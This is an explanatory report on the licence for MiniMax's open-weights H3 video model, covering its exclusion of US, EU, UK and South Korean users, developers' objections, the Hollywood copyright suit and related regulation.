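# Reactions to MiniMax's exclusion of US, EU, UK and South Korean users from the H3 open-weights licence

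## What MiniMax released and what its licence forbids

MiniMax H3 is an AI model that generates short video clips with sound. The Shanghai company MiniMax developed it and published its weights on 3 August 2026. Weights are a model's trained numerical parameters, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model without its maker's help. The licence does not cover the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Developers in those places objected. Commentators have variously attributed the exclusion to a copyright suit by Hollywood studios, regulation, MiniMax's commercial interest and Chinese state policy.

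MiniMax makes models for text, sound, images and video, and its consumer products include the video service Hailuo AI and the companionship app Talkie. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Yan Junjie founded the company in early 2022. MiniMax launched H3, which it sells to consumers as Hailuo 3.0, on 30 or 31 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights within days. It released them on 3 August, China time. Yicai's *通用视频模型MiniMax H3正式开源* (2026), a short notice in a Chinese business outlet, carried the announcement at 10:55 that morning (the evening of 2 August in New York) and did not mention any excluded countries.

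Developers had good reasons to want the model. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, ranks video models by asking viewers to choose between pairs of clips. H3 led the ranking for editing existing video, came second for making clips from text and took third place for animating a still image, according to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking*. On 4 August it scored 1,130 for editing with sound, 93 points ahead of the runner-up, according to Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 Commercial Use License*. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means viewers would prefer H3's clip to the runner-up's in about 63% of pairings. No other model in the top seven had open weights.

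Having the weights also lets developers do things that paid access does not. They can fine-tune the model, as The Decoder mentions, by training it further on their own footage, characters or visual style. They can also keep confidential material on their own machines, and they pay no charge per clip. Atlas Cloud (2026), which sells access to H3 running on its servers, charges $0.14 per second of video, or $2.10 for a clip of the maximum 15 seconds. It advises anyone who makes fewer than about 100 clips a month to pay for such access instead of running the model, though it has an obvious interest in that advice.

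### What MiniMax published and what it kept

The complete H3 system has three stages, according to the model card, the documentation that accompanies the weights. First, H3-Context-IR rewrites the user's prompt and any reference images, video or audio as a long structured description. For one of MiniMax's samples, a ten-second scene on a starship, the description specifies the captain's age and uniform, a cut at 4.5 seconds, the hum of the ship and a French horn in the score. H3-Base then turns the description into video with stereo sound, 768 pixels on the shorter side. Finally, H3-Regenerate-2K feeds this video back into the model with the original material to produce a sharper version at 2K resolution. Access to the original material lets the system recover small lettering and fine detail that an ordinary upscaling program would have to estimate.

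MiniMax published H3-Base and kept the other two components on its servers. H3-Base comes as two checkpoints, or sets of weights. One makes clips from text alone or from a first or last frame, and the other accepts up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips as references. Both produce clips of 4 to 15 seconds. The core network has 33 billion parameters, but users can compute the effect of about 13 billion of them in advance and leave those out of memory. With compression, the smallest working set of files is 42.5 gigabytes, compared with 123.6 at full precision. Atlas Cloud relays a claim from ComfyUI, a popular program for running image and video models at home, that a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory is enough.

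MiniMax says it left out H3-Context-IR because the component depends on several other models and services that the company hosts, and the model card contains no promise to release it. MiniMax says the 2K component is "not yet" available because of its complexity and will be released when it is ready. The company also held back its code for sparse attention, a technique that reduces the computation needed to generate long clips. It released only distilled weights, which it trained to reproduce the output of a slower version of H3. In late August, Comfy, the company behind ComfyUI, began offering the undistilled version to customers who buy an enterprise licence.

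Someone running H3 at home can therefore either write the structured descriptions themselves, with the help of MiniMax's prompting guides, and accept 768p, or send their material to MiniMax's servers for the first and last stages and pay for both. The choice affects quality, since MiniMax calls H3-Context-IR "critical" to the final result. The launch rankings probably measured the complete hosted system, so H3-Base alone may fall short of them. MiniMax also screens the text, images and video that pass through its servers for unlawful, pornographic or infringing content, but it cannot screen what a user makes with H3-Base alone.

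### Open weights, open source and the hosted API

A model has open weights if its developer publishes the trained parameters for download, under whatever terms the licence sets. Open source also requires that anyone be free to use, study, change and share the work, and that the licence not discriminate between users or purposes. MiniMax nevertheless calls H3 an "open-source release" in the model card, and Yicai's headline uses the Chinese term for open source, 开源.

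H3 has open weights but does not meet the definition of open source. The licence discriminates between users by location and, for commercial use, by revenue. It also bars them from using H3 or its outputs to improve any other AI model, and an acceptable-use policy prohibits other uses. Users also cannot fully study the system, because two of its three components are missing and the files MiniMax lists include no training data. The education company DeepLearning.AI headlined its report *Minimax's State-of-the-Art Video Model Is Only Minimally Open*. The requirement to credit MiniMax would not by itself disqualify the licence, since many open-source licences require some form of attribution.

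With a hosted API, the customer sends a request, and the provider runs the model on its own machines and sends back a finished clip. The customer never receives the weights. MiniMax offers this service worldwide, including in the countries that the weights licence excludes, under a separate contract.

### The terms of the H3 Community License

The MiniMax H3 Community License Agreement governs the published weights. According to Atlas Cloud's guide to the licence, its main restriction excludes users in the US, EU, UK and South Korea. Atlas Cloud profits when readers choose paid access over the weights, but two other sources support its account. In *People in the United States of America can't use this model*, a Hugging Face discussion, Shinku copied out the licence's definition of "Excluded Territories", which lists the same four. The developer nanguoyu, who redistributes the weights with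 the full licence attached in *MiniMax-H3-minirun*, also warns of a territorial restriction.

The licence grants permissions only within the "Applicable Territory", which is the world except the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States (Section I.5). Section V.4 extends the restriction to the videos H3 generates, forbidding people to use, copy, modify, distribute or display H3 "or any of their Outputs or results outside the Applicable Territory". The acceptable-use policy repeats this as its first prohibited use. An advertising agency could therefore have permission to generate a clip in Singapore but breach the licence by showing it in Berlin. For a commercial studio, this may matter more than the ban on running the model, because the excluded countries include several of the world's largest advertising markets.

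Within the Applicable Territory, the licence is fairly permissive. A user may fine-tune H3 and owns the resulting derivative model (Section VI.1). Anyone who passes H3 on must include the agreement and a copyright notice. A commercial product built on H3 must display the name "MiniMax H3" prominently in its interface (Section IV.2). The licence encourages labelling clips as AI-generated but does not require it. Companies that offer H3 to their own customers must also hold those customers to the use restrictions, build and test safeguards against abuse, provide a channel for complaints and suspend repeat offenders.

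Commercial use is free until a company's commercial products and services bring in more than $20 million a year, above which it needs MiniMax's prior written authorisation (Section IV.1). *MiniMax-H3-NF4*, a repository with a compressed version of H3, also describes commercial use as free up to a threshold. Comfy, which became the only official reseller of H3 commercial licences in late August, contradicts this in *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026), which says that anyone who runs the model locally for business needs to buy a licence. The article cites no clause for that, and it describes the licence of MiniMax's music model as free for companies below $20 million. The wording that Atlas Cloud reports from Section IV.1 is better evidence than a reseller's summary, so a small firm in the Applicable Territory appears to need no paid licence.

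The licence's liability terms all favour MiniMax. The company claims no rights over the videos and leaves users "entirely responsible" for them (Section VI.4). It supplies the model as is and does not guarantee that it is free of infringement (Section VII.2). If a third party sues MiniMax over something a user did with H3, the user must defend the company and cover its losses (Section VI.3). If a film studio sued a user over a clip containing one of its characters, MiniMax would not help the user. Under the API contract, by contrast, MiniMax undertakes to defend customers against patent and copyright claims if they notify it promptly, let it run the defence and meet several other conditions. That promise does not cover claims over trademarks or a person's likeness.

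Hong Kong law governs the weights licence, and disputes go to Hong Kong courts. The licensor is Nanonoble Pte. Ltd., and "Pte. Ltd." is the suffix used by Singapore private companies.

### What three users may do

Suppose a hobbyist in Berlin wants to animate family photographs on her own computer. The licence gives her no permission to run H3, fine-tune it or post what it produces. Renting a server in Brazil would not solve the problem, because posting the clip from Berlin would still be a display outside the Applicable Territory. She can apply for a separate licence, which MiniMax offers to people in the excluded countries who commit to safeguards in line with local law. She can also pay for the hosted API.

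A hobbyist in São Paulo may download the same files, run them, train them on his own footage and sell the clips. He pays nothing as long as his revenue stays under $20 million a year. But if he posts a video on a worldwide platform and it reaches viewers in Berlin and Los Angeles, then on a literal reading of Section V.4 he has displayed an output where the licence forbids it. Sharing his fine-tuned version on Hugging Face raises a similar question, since Hugging Face is an American company and people in every country can download from it.

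A US company with $50 million in revenue that uses MiniMax's hosted API never accepts the Community License, so the territorial limits, the revenue threshold and the duty to display MiniMax's name do not apply to it. It gets 2K video directly and may show the results in the United States and Europe. In return, the API contract allows MiniMax to use the company's inputs and clips to improve MiniMax's services, which could trouble an agency working on an unannounced product. If the company's engineers downloaded H3-Base to fine-tune it in their own office, they would need a separate licence, just as the hobbyist in Berlin does.

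### Whether anything blocked downloads

The exclusion is a contract term, and its effect depends on whether people obey it. The download instructions in MiniMax's model card are ordinary Hugging Face commands, with no mention of a location check. In MiniMax's Hugging Face discussion thread *Any License Question Ask here!*, one commenter observed that nothing stops people in the excluded countries from downloading the model and predicted that only companies would comply.

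One Chinese trade report says that some users could not download the weights normally. Either a deliberate block or heavy traffic in the first hours could have caused this, but the other evidence points away from a block. ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Community Quants* (2026) lists four repositories of compressed versions that developers had posted by the end of 3 August. One later derivative model, *minimax h3 gguf*, shows 700,828 downloads in a single month, even though its page warns users that the licence excludes some jurisdictions. The figure shows that the files were easy to obtain, but Hugging Face counts file requests rather than people and publishes no breakdown by country, so it is unclear how many of those downloads came from the excluded countries. Comfy, MiniMax's own commercial partner, told its users in late August that "anyone can download H3 and start creating".

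## The first days: developers' objections and MiniMax's answers

American users began complaining about the licence on the day MiniMax published the weights. At 21:02 China time that evening, about ten hours after Yicai's notice of the release, the Chinese technology outlet Kuai Keji reported in *国产大模型MiniMax H3禁止美国人使用* (2026) that some Americans were unhappy that they could not even download H3. Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, had by then replied on X, attributing the restriction on Americans to the copyright suit between MiniMax and major Hollywood studios. He added that Americans who wanted to deploy H3 could apply for permission if they committed to content controls that meet US law. The trade outlet CBINEWS gave the same account of his reply the next morning in *由于版权问题，MiniMax H3被迫取消欧美地区开源* (2026).

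The fullest exchange took place on Hugging Face, in the thread where MiniMax invited licence questions. The company posted a long question-and-answer text (the Q&A below) and two shorter statements, one for Americans and one for people in the EU, the UK and South Korea. By 4 August users had added about seven comments, and MiniMax had answered twice, with one sentence each time. The comments are a good guide to the objections but don't reliably show how many developers shared them, because people who post in a licence thread mostly have a problem with the licence.

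### Lawsuit, regulation and control of the weights

MiniMax wrote that the American exclusion "stems from our ongoing generative video copyright litigation with major Hollywood studios", while for the EU, the UK and South Korea it cited rules on AI-generated video that were still changing. In the Q&A, however, it listed the United States among the places with unsettled regulation and mentioned the lawsuit as a further consideration. The difference matters to an American developer deciding whether to wait, because a lawsuit ends in a judgment or a settlement, while regulation may keep changing indefinitely.

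The Q&A gives little legal detail. MiniMax listed people's likenesses, copyright, content safety and responsible deployment as its concerns. The only law it named was the EU AI Act, and it did not identify a provision that publishing H3 would breach. It also seems to have written the text in a hurry, since in the first heading it asks why the licence is "currently limited to" the four places that the licence excludes.

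Developers saw an obvious inconsistency in MiniMax's position, because it was selling access to H3 in the same countries where it said the law was too uncertain for the model. MiniMax answered that it was concerned about control, not the model itself. On its own servers it can apply safeguards against misuse involving minors, copyright infringement and unsafe content. If a customer asks for a clip of a famous film character, for example, MiniMax can refuse the request or withhold the finished clip. Once someone has downloaded the weights, MiniMax can no longer intervene, and the user can retrain the model or pass it on.

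This is a reasonable account of why a company would treat downloads and paid access differently, but on its own it would be a reason to withhold the weights from everyone. A user in São Paulo who runs H3-Base is as far beyond MiniMax's control as a user in Berlin and can make the same infringing clip. To explain why it excluded these four places, MiniMax also needs its claim that the legal risk is greater there.

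MiniMax said it could either wait until every jurisdiction had clear rules, which might take a long time, or release H3 at once under a limited licence and widen the licence later. It chose the second and described the limit as "not yet" rather than "not ever". The Q&A does not discuss intermediate options, such as allowing non-commercial use everywhere and requiring a separate licence only from businesses in the excluded countries. That would have satisfied most hobbyists, but it might not have reduced the risk from the lawsuit much, since a studio can object to a hobbyist's clip of its characters as well as to a company's.

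The company also promised to keep reviewing regulation, keep the hosted API available worldwide, listen to the people affected, and announce changes to the licence openly "instead of making silent updates". It gave no dates and did not say what legal development would be enough for it to lift the restriction.

### The complaint that MiniMax had promoted H3 as open

The longest critical comment in the thread was more about the launch than the law. The commenter thanked MiniMax for its transparency but found its strategy hard to understand. They wrote that MiniMax had heavily promoted H3 as an open-weights release and then excluded developers in the US, EU, UK and South Korea, whom they considered a substantial part of the community it was addressing. They asked why MiniMax had not mentioned the restrictions before the release. In their view, weights that anyone can download are "not meaningfully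 open" if many of the intended users have no legal right to run them.

MiniMax's launch material largely supports this complaint. In its announcement of 30 or 31 July, *An Open Model Breaking the Boundaries Between Tasks and Modalities*, the company contrasted H3 with the closed models that dominate video generation, and said it would publish the weights to support the open-source community and help users build customised versions. The only hint of a limit was that publication would be "subject to applicable laws and regulations". Companies use that phrase routinely, so an American or German developer reading it in July had no particular reason to expect an exclusion. On the day of the release MiniMax went further with the headline "MiniMax H3 Is Now Open Source", which still appears in *New Releases*, the company's list of announcements.

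Nobody from MiniMax told the commenter on Hugging Face why the company had not announced the limits earlier. MiniMax did change its wording afterwards. In the same list of announcements, it calls two later models, Music 3.0 and the image generator H3-Image, open-weight rather than open source. The new wording is more accurate, whether or not the criticism prompted it.

### Research outputs and misuse

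Another user praised the release as "Incredible work" but asked whether people in the excluded countries really needed a formal licence "just to post research outputs". As worded, the licence does require one, because its territorial limit also covers the clips H3 generates. MiniMax's reply answered only the user's second question, about the application form, and the Q&A does not discuss outputs.

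A university group in Seoul, for example, that wanted to compare the published H3-Base with other video models and print sample frames in a paper would need a separate licence both to run the model and to show the frames. Paying for the hosted API would let the group publish frames, because a different contract covers those clips. But the API runs the complete system, including the two components that MiniMax did not release, so the group would no longer be studying the model that other people can download.

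A third objection was that MiniMax could not check what licence holders did. The company had said it would grant licences to applicants who commit to controls in line with local law, and one commenter asked how it would verify that they were not misusing the model. MiniMax did not reply. The question is hard for the company because, in its argument about the API, it justified the exclusion by saying that it cannot supervise people who hold the weights, and an approved applicant in London also holds them. A separate licence would bind a named person or company to written obligations, and MiniMax could sue the holder or withdraw permission. That is some protection against a business with assets and a public product, but very little against a private user whose clips MiniMax never sees.

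The creator of Sulpur 2, an uncensored version of the open video model LTX 2.3, asked in the thread whether the rules would allow a similar fine-tune of H3 and a public website to host it. This was close to what MiniMax said it feared. The developer added that there would "of course be filters for legality", which raised the question of which filters MiniMax would consider adequate. By 4 August the company had not answered the comment.

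### The application form

The user who had asked about research outputs also asked why the form for a separate licence was on Feishu, a Chinese workplace service, rather than on Hugging Face or MiniMax's own site. Feishu belongs to ByteDance, whose Seedance video models compete with H3, so applicants were entering their company details on a rival's service. MiniMax replied that it "will use MiniMax domain very soon", but the link to the form that Lee posted later in the thread still led to Feishu.

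The form caused a more serious problem for individuals. The person who posted the long complaint about the launch had asked whether there was a realistic timeline for removing the restrictions, and what an individual hobbyist or independent developer would have to demonstrate to get a licence. Lee, posting as ryanlee-dev, replied "apply will auto get access" to a user called Slyrox, apparently the same person, and included the link. The next commenter thanked him, pointed out that the form required the full legal name of the applicant's company, and asked what someone without a company should enter so that MiniMax would issue the permission to them as a natural person.

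The question matters because the answer determines who holds the licence. A hobbyist who types in her own name might receive a valid permission, or one made out to a company that does not exist. MiniMax's two short statements invite applications from "persons" in the excluded countries, which in legal English covers individuals as well as companies, but the Q&A mentions only organisations. The form followed the Q&A, perhaps because whoever built it had businesses in mind. Lee had still not replied as of 4 August.

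### Review or automatic access

Lee's remark is also difficult to reconcile with what MiniMax had said about approving applicants. The company described the process in three ways, and each asks less of the applicant than the one before:

- According to the Q&A, MiniMax reviews how the applicant intends to deploy H3, confirms that suitable controls are in place, and then "may authorize usage".
- According to the two short statements, MiniMax will grant a licence to applicants who commit to putting such controls in place.
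- According to Lee, people who apply get access automatically.

MiniMax still gave the press the stricter version. On 5 August, after Lee's comment, *中 미니맥스, 최신 영상 AI 모델 'H3' 韓·美·EU 사용 제한* (박, 2026) relayed a *South China Morning Post* report to Korean readers. According to that report, MiniMax examines the developer's purpose, method of distribution, compliance arrangements and safeguards, and approves the use if it finds them appropriate.

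Lee's five words can be read in a way that fits. He was writing quickly, in informal English, to someone who had asked about hobbyists. He may have meant that such applicants would have no trouble, or that permission would follow without further correspondence once they had accepted the conditions. He may also have been describing a form that approved everyone. No applicant in the thread reported receiving a licence or a refusal, so the exchange does not show which reading is right.

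MiniMax left unclear whether it reviewed applications for the separate licence or approved them automatically, and the severity of the exclusion depends a good deal on which it did. If approval was automatic, the licence cannot have worked as a safety check, but it could still have been useful to MiniMax. Each applicant would have given a name and accepted obligations under local law, so the company could later show a court or regulator that it had not simply offered the weights to the public in that country. The practical burden on applicants would be small, since they would only spend a few minutes on a form and take responsibility for whatever the commitments turned out to require. If MiniMax did review each case, small developers faced an uncertain wait and a standard that nobody had defined for them.

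### Later answers on individuals and timing

The nearest thing to a later answer came in late August, when Comfy began selling commercial licences for H3. Its licensing guide, updated on 1 September, describes them as "available globally". Comfy offers a Professional plan with a fixed monthly price, for studios and teams of up to ten users, and an annual Enterprise plan for companies that build MiniMax's models into their products. It publishes no prices, and customers apply through its contact form.

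The word "globally" suggests that a studio in Los Angeles or London could buy permission from Comfy and skip MiniMax's form. That would be a real change from early August. But Comfy does not mention the excluded countries in the guide, or say whether its licence replaces the separate licence or whether buyers there must still commit to safeguards. Comfy's summary also conflicts with the Community License on whether small firms have to pay, so a studio would be wise to get written confirmation that Comfy's licence covers its country.

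Comfy's guidance is even less useful to individuals who want H3 for private use. Comfy tells them that only commercial work requires a licence, so a hobbyist in Munich might wrongly conclude that she needed no permission. Comfy also did not address what a person without a company should enter in MiniMax's form.

The best evidence on timing is MiniMax's next comparable release, H3-Image, published on 10 November, fourteen weeks after H3. EconoTimes' *MiniMax H3-Image License Restricts Use Across Four Markets* (2026) reported that its community licence excludes the same four markets. MiniMax had promised to reassess the limits and announce any change openly, but its list of announcements up to H3-Image includes no widening of H3's territory. The new licence shows that MiniMax still thought the exclusion worth having, and that developers who had asked for a timeline in August were no closer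 to one. It does not show that "not yet" was insincere, because fourteen weeks is a short time for litigation or legislation.

### Thanks, surprise and indifference

Many people who wrote about H3 were pleased to have it. In a separate Hugging Face discussion, the developers of TongFlow, an open-source studio program for AI-generated media, thanked MiniMax for "open-sourcing" the model and announced that their software now supported it. They also thanked Comfy's developers for compressed weights that cut the full set of files from 498 gigabytes to about 63, which made it practical to run H3 on a single graphics card. Even in the licence thread, one user offered Lee unpaid help with code, data collection and training after the exchange about company names.

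Others were surprised that MiniMax had given away such a strong model. In a programmers' forum discussion about running H3 on Apple computers, one laptop owner rated it above every proprietary video model, including Google's Veo, and could hardly believe that the company had released the weights. The rankings that The Decoder reported put H3 first only in editing, but no open model had led any of them before, so the surprise is understandable. Much of the forum discussion was about speed and memory. The laptop owner needed more than an hour to make a nine-second clip, which another user made in two minutes on a gaming card.

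A few users noticed the territorial limit and did not mind it. Shinku asked on Hugging Face whether Americans were barred from using H3, but was not American and was "just curious" about how a US-based site could host such a model. After somebody posted a link to MiniMax's Q&A, Shinku replied that it explained everything and closed the discussion, although the Q&A does not address Hugging Face's position. In the main licence thread, another user wrote only "Too bad I can't read", presumably a joke about ignoring the terms.

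Atlas Cloud observed that people arguing online about commercial use of H3 often reached opposite conclusions because some were talking about the hosted API and others about the weights. H3 was available worldwide through the API, even though the licence for the weights excluded the United States.

A technical limit frustrated some developers more than the legal one did. In a later discussion, *Any plans to release a non-distilled base model for training?*, a user compared MiniMax to Prometheus and called the release an "immense gift", but explained that H3 was very hard to teach new concepts because MiniMax had published only distilled weights. The difficulty comes from guidance, a technique that makes a video model follow its prompt closely. A program normally runs the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference between the results.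 MiniMax had trained the published weights to produce the exaggerated result in a single run, an ability that ordinary fine-tuning does not preserve. A second developer in the discussion reported that during fine-tuning the measured training error falls as it should, but the model gradually follows prompts less faithfully and its motion changes speed.

That developer asked MiniMax for the undistilled weights or, failing that, the equations it had used, and complained that people were "wasting a huge amount of time and money" on workarounds. Neither developer mentioned the excluded countries. The first even told MiniMax that a "limited or research-only release" of the undistilled weights would be very welcome.

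## Whether the lawsuit and regulation explain the exclusions

MiniMax said it excluded US users because of its litigation with Hollywood studios, and users in the EU, the UK and South Korea because of unsettled regulation. The court record allows a fairly close test of the first explanation. The second is harder to test because MiniMax named no specific provision, but the licences it chose for its other models provide some evidence.

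### The studios' complaint

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax on 16 September 2025 in the federal court for the Central District of California. Disney's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) names as defendants MiniMax, Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology (the Chinese company that does business under the MiniMax name) and Nanonoble, the Singapore company listed as developer of the Hailuo app. Nanonoble is also the licensor of H3's weights.

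The complaint concerns Hailuo AI and the models that ran it in 2025, before H3. The studios allege that MiniMax copied their films and programmes to train the service, and infringed again whenever it produced a picture or clip of one of their characters. For example, a subscriber who typed a simple request for Darth Vader got a downloadable video of him with MiniMax's branding on it. The studios also object that MiniMax advertised Hailuo with the Joker on Instagram and a Minion on WeChat, and marketed it as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket".

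MiniMax could answer that its subscribers, not the company, make the infringing clips. The studios therefore argued that even then MiniMax would be liable for infringement that it encouraged, or that it profited from and could have stopped. They pointed out that Hailuo already refused requests for violence or nudity and by default rewrote users' prompts before generating anything, so MiniMax could also have refused requests for characters such as Darth Vader. On 27 August 2025 they had sent the company a list of characters, including Bart Simpson and Shrek. By their account it gave no substantive reply, and they sued 20 days later.

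The studios want either damages and MiniMax's profits or, if they prefer, statutory damages of up to $150,000 for each work infringed. A finding that MiniMax infringed 500 works would therefore allow up to $75 million in statutory damages, however many videos subscribers had made. The studios also want an injunction against "offering Hailuo AI without appropriate copyright protection measures".

For H3, the requested injunction probably matters more than the damages. MiniMax could comply with an injunction by filtering its hosted service, but it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. The request therefore gave MiniMax good reason not to offer the weights to the American public, even if it expected to win on damages.

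### The May 2026 ruling and the counterclaims

Three months after suing, the studios had not served the complaint on any defendant, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases. Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. ordered them to explain why he should not dismiss the suit, and they pursued service in China through the Hague Convention. MiniMax and Nanonoble then asked him to dismiss it on other grounds. According to MLex's *MiniMax, Nanonoble push for dismissal of studios' US copyright case* (2026), they argued in their last brief that the studios had identified no scraping, copying or model development in the United States, and that users chose what each clip showed.

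On 22 May Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the suit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026). Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives his reasons. He found that an application to register MINIMAX as an American trademark was enough, at this stage, to give the court jurisdiction. He accepted that sufficiently distinctive characters have their own copyright protection and that the studios had identified dozens of them. He also found that the studios' samples made it plausible that Hailuo "readily produces infringing images when prompted", and that the advertising supported the claim that the defendants had encouraged infringement. His opinion includes one of the samples, showing R2-D2 and C-3PO, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss*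 (2026).

Blumenfeld's ruling did not establish that MiniMax infringed, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the factual allegations are true. The ruling also left open whether the training was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. But MiniMax lost its argument that the court had no power over it about ten weeks before it published H3's weights, and that timing supports the company's explanation for the exclusions.

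In June Nanonoble filed counterclaims. According to MLex's *Nanonoble says it's shieled from movie studios' US copyright claims* (2026), it argues that the studios' lawyers and investigators accepted Hailuo's terms of service when they signed in to make their examples. Those terms require users to cover Nanonoble's losses from claims related to their use of the tool, so the studios might have to pay back whatever they won. The studios answered later that month that the terms were not enforceable against them. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Disney seeks to invalidate Hailuo AI’s Terms of Use* (2026) says the counterclaim is, as far as its author knows, the first of its kind in AI copyright litigation, and that the number of defences the studios raised suggests it is serious.

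The case still appears to be pending. 박 reported on 5 August that it was proceeding on the merits, and no judgment or settlement had come to light by early December 2026.

The counterclaim is relevant to H3 because the weights licence contains a similar indemnity. If the court decides that Hailuo's terms do not bind the studios, MiniMax could not rely on the H3 indemnity in a similar dispute. MiniMax therefore had a reason to want further protection in the United States when it published the weights.

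### The law in the EU, the UK and South Korea

The EU AI Act is the only law MiniMax named, and its timing is consistent with it having influenced the licence. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission gained the power to fine them on 2 August 2026, the day before MiniMax published H3's weights. The Commission's guidelines treat a text-to-video model as general-purpose if its training used enough computation, and a model of H3's size very probably qualifies. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, but not from these two duties.

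MiniMax already publishes such a summary for M3, which produces text, and its *Terms & Policy* offers the summary to customers who want to deploy the company's models in the EU. A summary for H3 would be more awkward to publish during the Hollywood case, because the studios' lawyers would search it for evidence about their films. But excluding Europeans from the weights licence does not remove the duty to publish one, because the Act also covers models supplied through an API, and MiniMax sells API access to H3 in the EU.

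Article 50 of the Act fits MiniMax's argument better. It requires providers of AI systems that generate sound, images or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The original start date was also 2 August 2026, although the Commission had proposed extra time for systems already on the market. MiniMax can mark every clip it makes on its own servers, but someone running H3-Base can leave the mark out. It is less clear whether the publisher of bare weights is responsible for marking or only the company that builds a product from them. If marking was the main worry, MiniMax could have required users to label their clips, but the H3 licence only encourages it.

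Two European courts gave different answers in November 2025 on whether a model's weights can be an unlawful copy of the works used to train it. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion, an image model with open weights, was not an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs it was trained on. Getty obtained permission to appeal. In a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised.

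Under the Munich court's reasoning, a company that published weights able to reproduce a film scene might be distributing a copy of that scene. Selling access through an API would not raise that problem, because the weights stay on the company's servers. This is a better legal reason for treating downloads and hosted access differently in Europe than any MiniMax gave, but its *Q&A About License* does not mention it.

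Regulation explains the British exclusion less well. On 3 August 2026 the UK had no general AI statute and no general duty to label synthetic video. Its government had been consulting on how copyright should apply to AI training, and MiniMax may have had this kind of uncertainty in mind. British law makes it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, but the offence is aimed at the person who creates it.

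South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies that offer generative AI to label its output and clearly disclose realistic deepfakes, and it requires large foreign providers to appoint a representative in the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised at least a year without fines. These duties fall on companies offering AI products and services, so they apply more obviously to MiniMax's API than to a file of weights.

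These laws allowed MiniMax to publish H3, but they required compliance work and left some uncertainty about who would be legally responsible for clips other people made. Much of that burden also applied to the API, and MiniMax accepted it there.

### How the licences compare

If regulation or the lawsuit determined the list of excluded countries, the list should vary with the type of model and the company's legal position. The table compares H3 with one Tencent model and four other MiniMax models.

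| Model | Developer | What it produces | Places the licence excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | Tencent | Images | EU, UK, South Korea |
| M2.7 | MiniMax | Text | None reported |
| M3 | MiniMax | Text | None reported; MiniMax supports customers deploying it in the EU |
| H3 (3 August 2026) | MiniMax | Video with sound | US, EU, UK, South Korea |
| Music 3.0 (13 August 2026) | MiniMax | Music | None |
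| H3-Image (10 November 2026) | MiniMax | Images | US, EU, UK, South Korea |

Tencent's licence is the most useful comparison because the H3 licence shares some of its wording. In *License...?*, the Hugging Face user CyborgPaloma copied out long passages of Tencent's licence as a warning to other developers. It forbids people to "use, reproduce, modify, distribute, or display" the model or its outputs outside the permitted territory. The H3 clause that Atlas Cloud quotes has the same five verbs in the same order. Both companies also ban using their models to improve anyone else's.

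MiniMax or its lawyers therefore probably started from Tencent's text, or from a template that both companies used. If so, they may have inherited the EU, UK and South Korean exclusions without analysing H3 afresh, which would explain why MiniMax said so little about the law in those places. Tencent apparently applied its terms to more than visual models, since CyborgPaloma was even more disappointed by the restrictions on Tencent's translation model.

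Unlike Tencent, MiniMax also excluded the United States. Shinku thought H3 was "probably the first model prohibited in USA". The obvious difference between the two companies is that MiniMax is a defendant in the studios' lawsuit and Tencent is not. That could explain the added exclusion, though the companies may also have had different commercial or political reasons.

MiniMax does not restrict all its models by country, as its text models show. *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, by Old Zhang's AI Learning, reports that MiniMax required written permission for commercial use of M2.7. After developers complained, the company revised the licence to state that personal use, including writing code on one's own machine, was free. The article mentions no territorial limit.

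NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M3* describes M3 as ready for non-commercial use. M3 accepts images and video but produces only text. MiniMax presumably trained it on video too, so studios could object to its training, but it cannot generate clips of characters such as Darth Vader. If M3's licence has no territorial limit, MiniMax probably restricted H3 because of what H3 can produce.

Music 3.0 is the strongest evidence against a general regulatory explanation. MiniMax published it ten days after H3 without excluding any country, and the rules had not become clearer in between. Article 50 and South Korea's labelling duty both cover synthetic sound as well as video. A music model can also imitate a real singer's voice, which raises the same kind of likeness problem as a video of a real actor. If uncertainty about AI-generated media had been enough to make MiniMax exclude the four places from H3, it would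 have excluded them from Music 3.0 too.

The H3-Image licence has the same four exclusions as H3's, which supports the same explanation. MiniMax again sells API access alongside the weights, according to EconoTimes. The studios' complaint covers images as well as video, so their dispute with MiniMax extends to a model that can draw Spider-Man but not to one that composes music. MiniMax's choices in August and November suggest that it was worried about pictures of recognisable characters and people.

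The lawsuit explains the American exclusion better than the other three. Spider-Man also has copyright protection in Japan, Canada and Brazil, and MiniMax excluded none of them. The whole pattern would make sense if MiniMax used a shared template for visual models and added the United States because of the lawsuit. But MiniMax has released only two visual models and one music model under these terms, and it may just have reused the H3 licence for H3-Image. Different staff may also have drafted the Music 3.0 licence.

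### Why MiniMax still sells H3 to Americans

The hosted API seriously weakens the lawsuit explanation because, under the studios' own legal theories, it exposes MiniMax to more liability than the weights would. When a subscriber in Chicago asks for a clip of Darth Vader, MiniMax's service makes it, and MiniMax could have refused the request and is paid for it. The studios rely on all of these facts in their complaint. If the same person runs H3-Base at home, MiniMax does not make the clip, cannot stop it and earns nothing from it.

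MiniMax kept selling its API, and the API contract promises, with conditions, to defend customers against copyright claims. A company that only wanted to reduce its legal risk in American courts would have withdrawn the API first.

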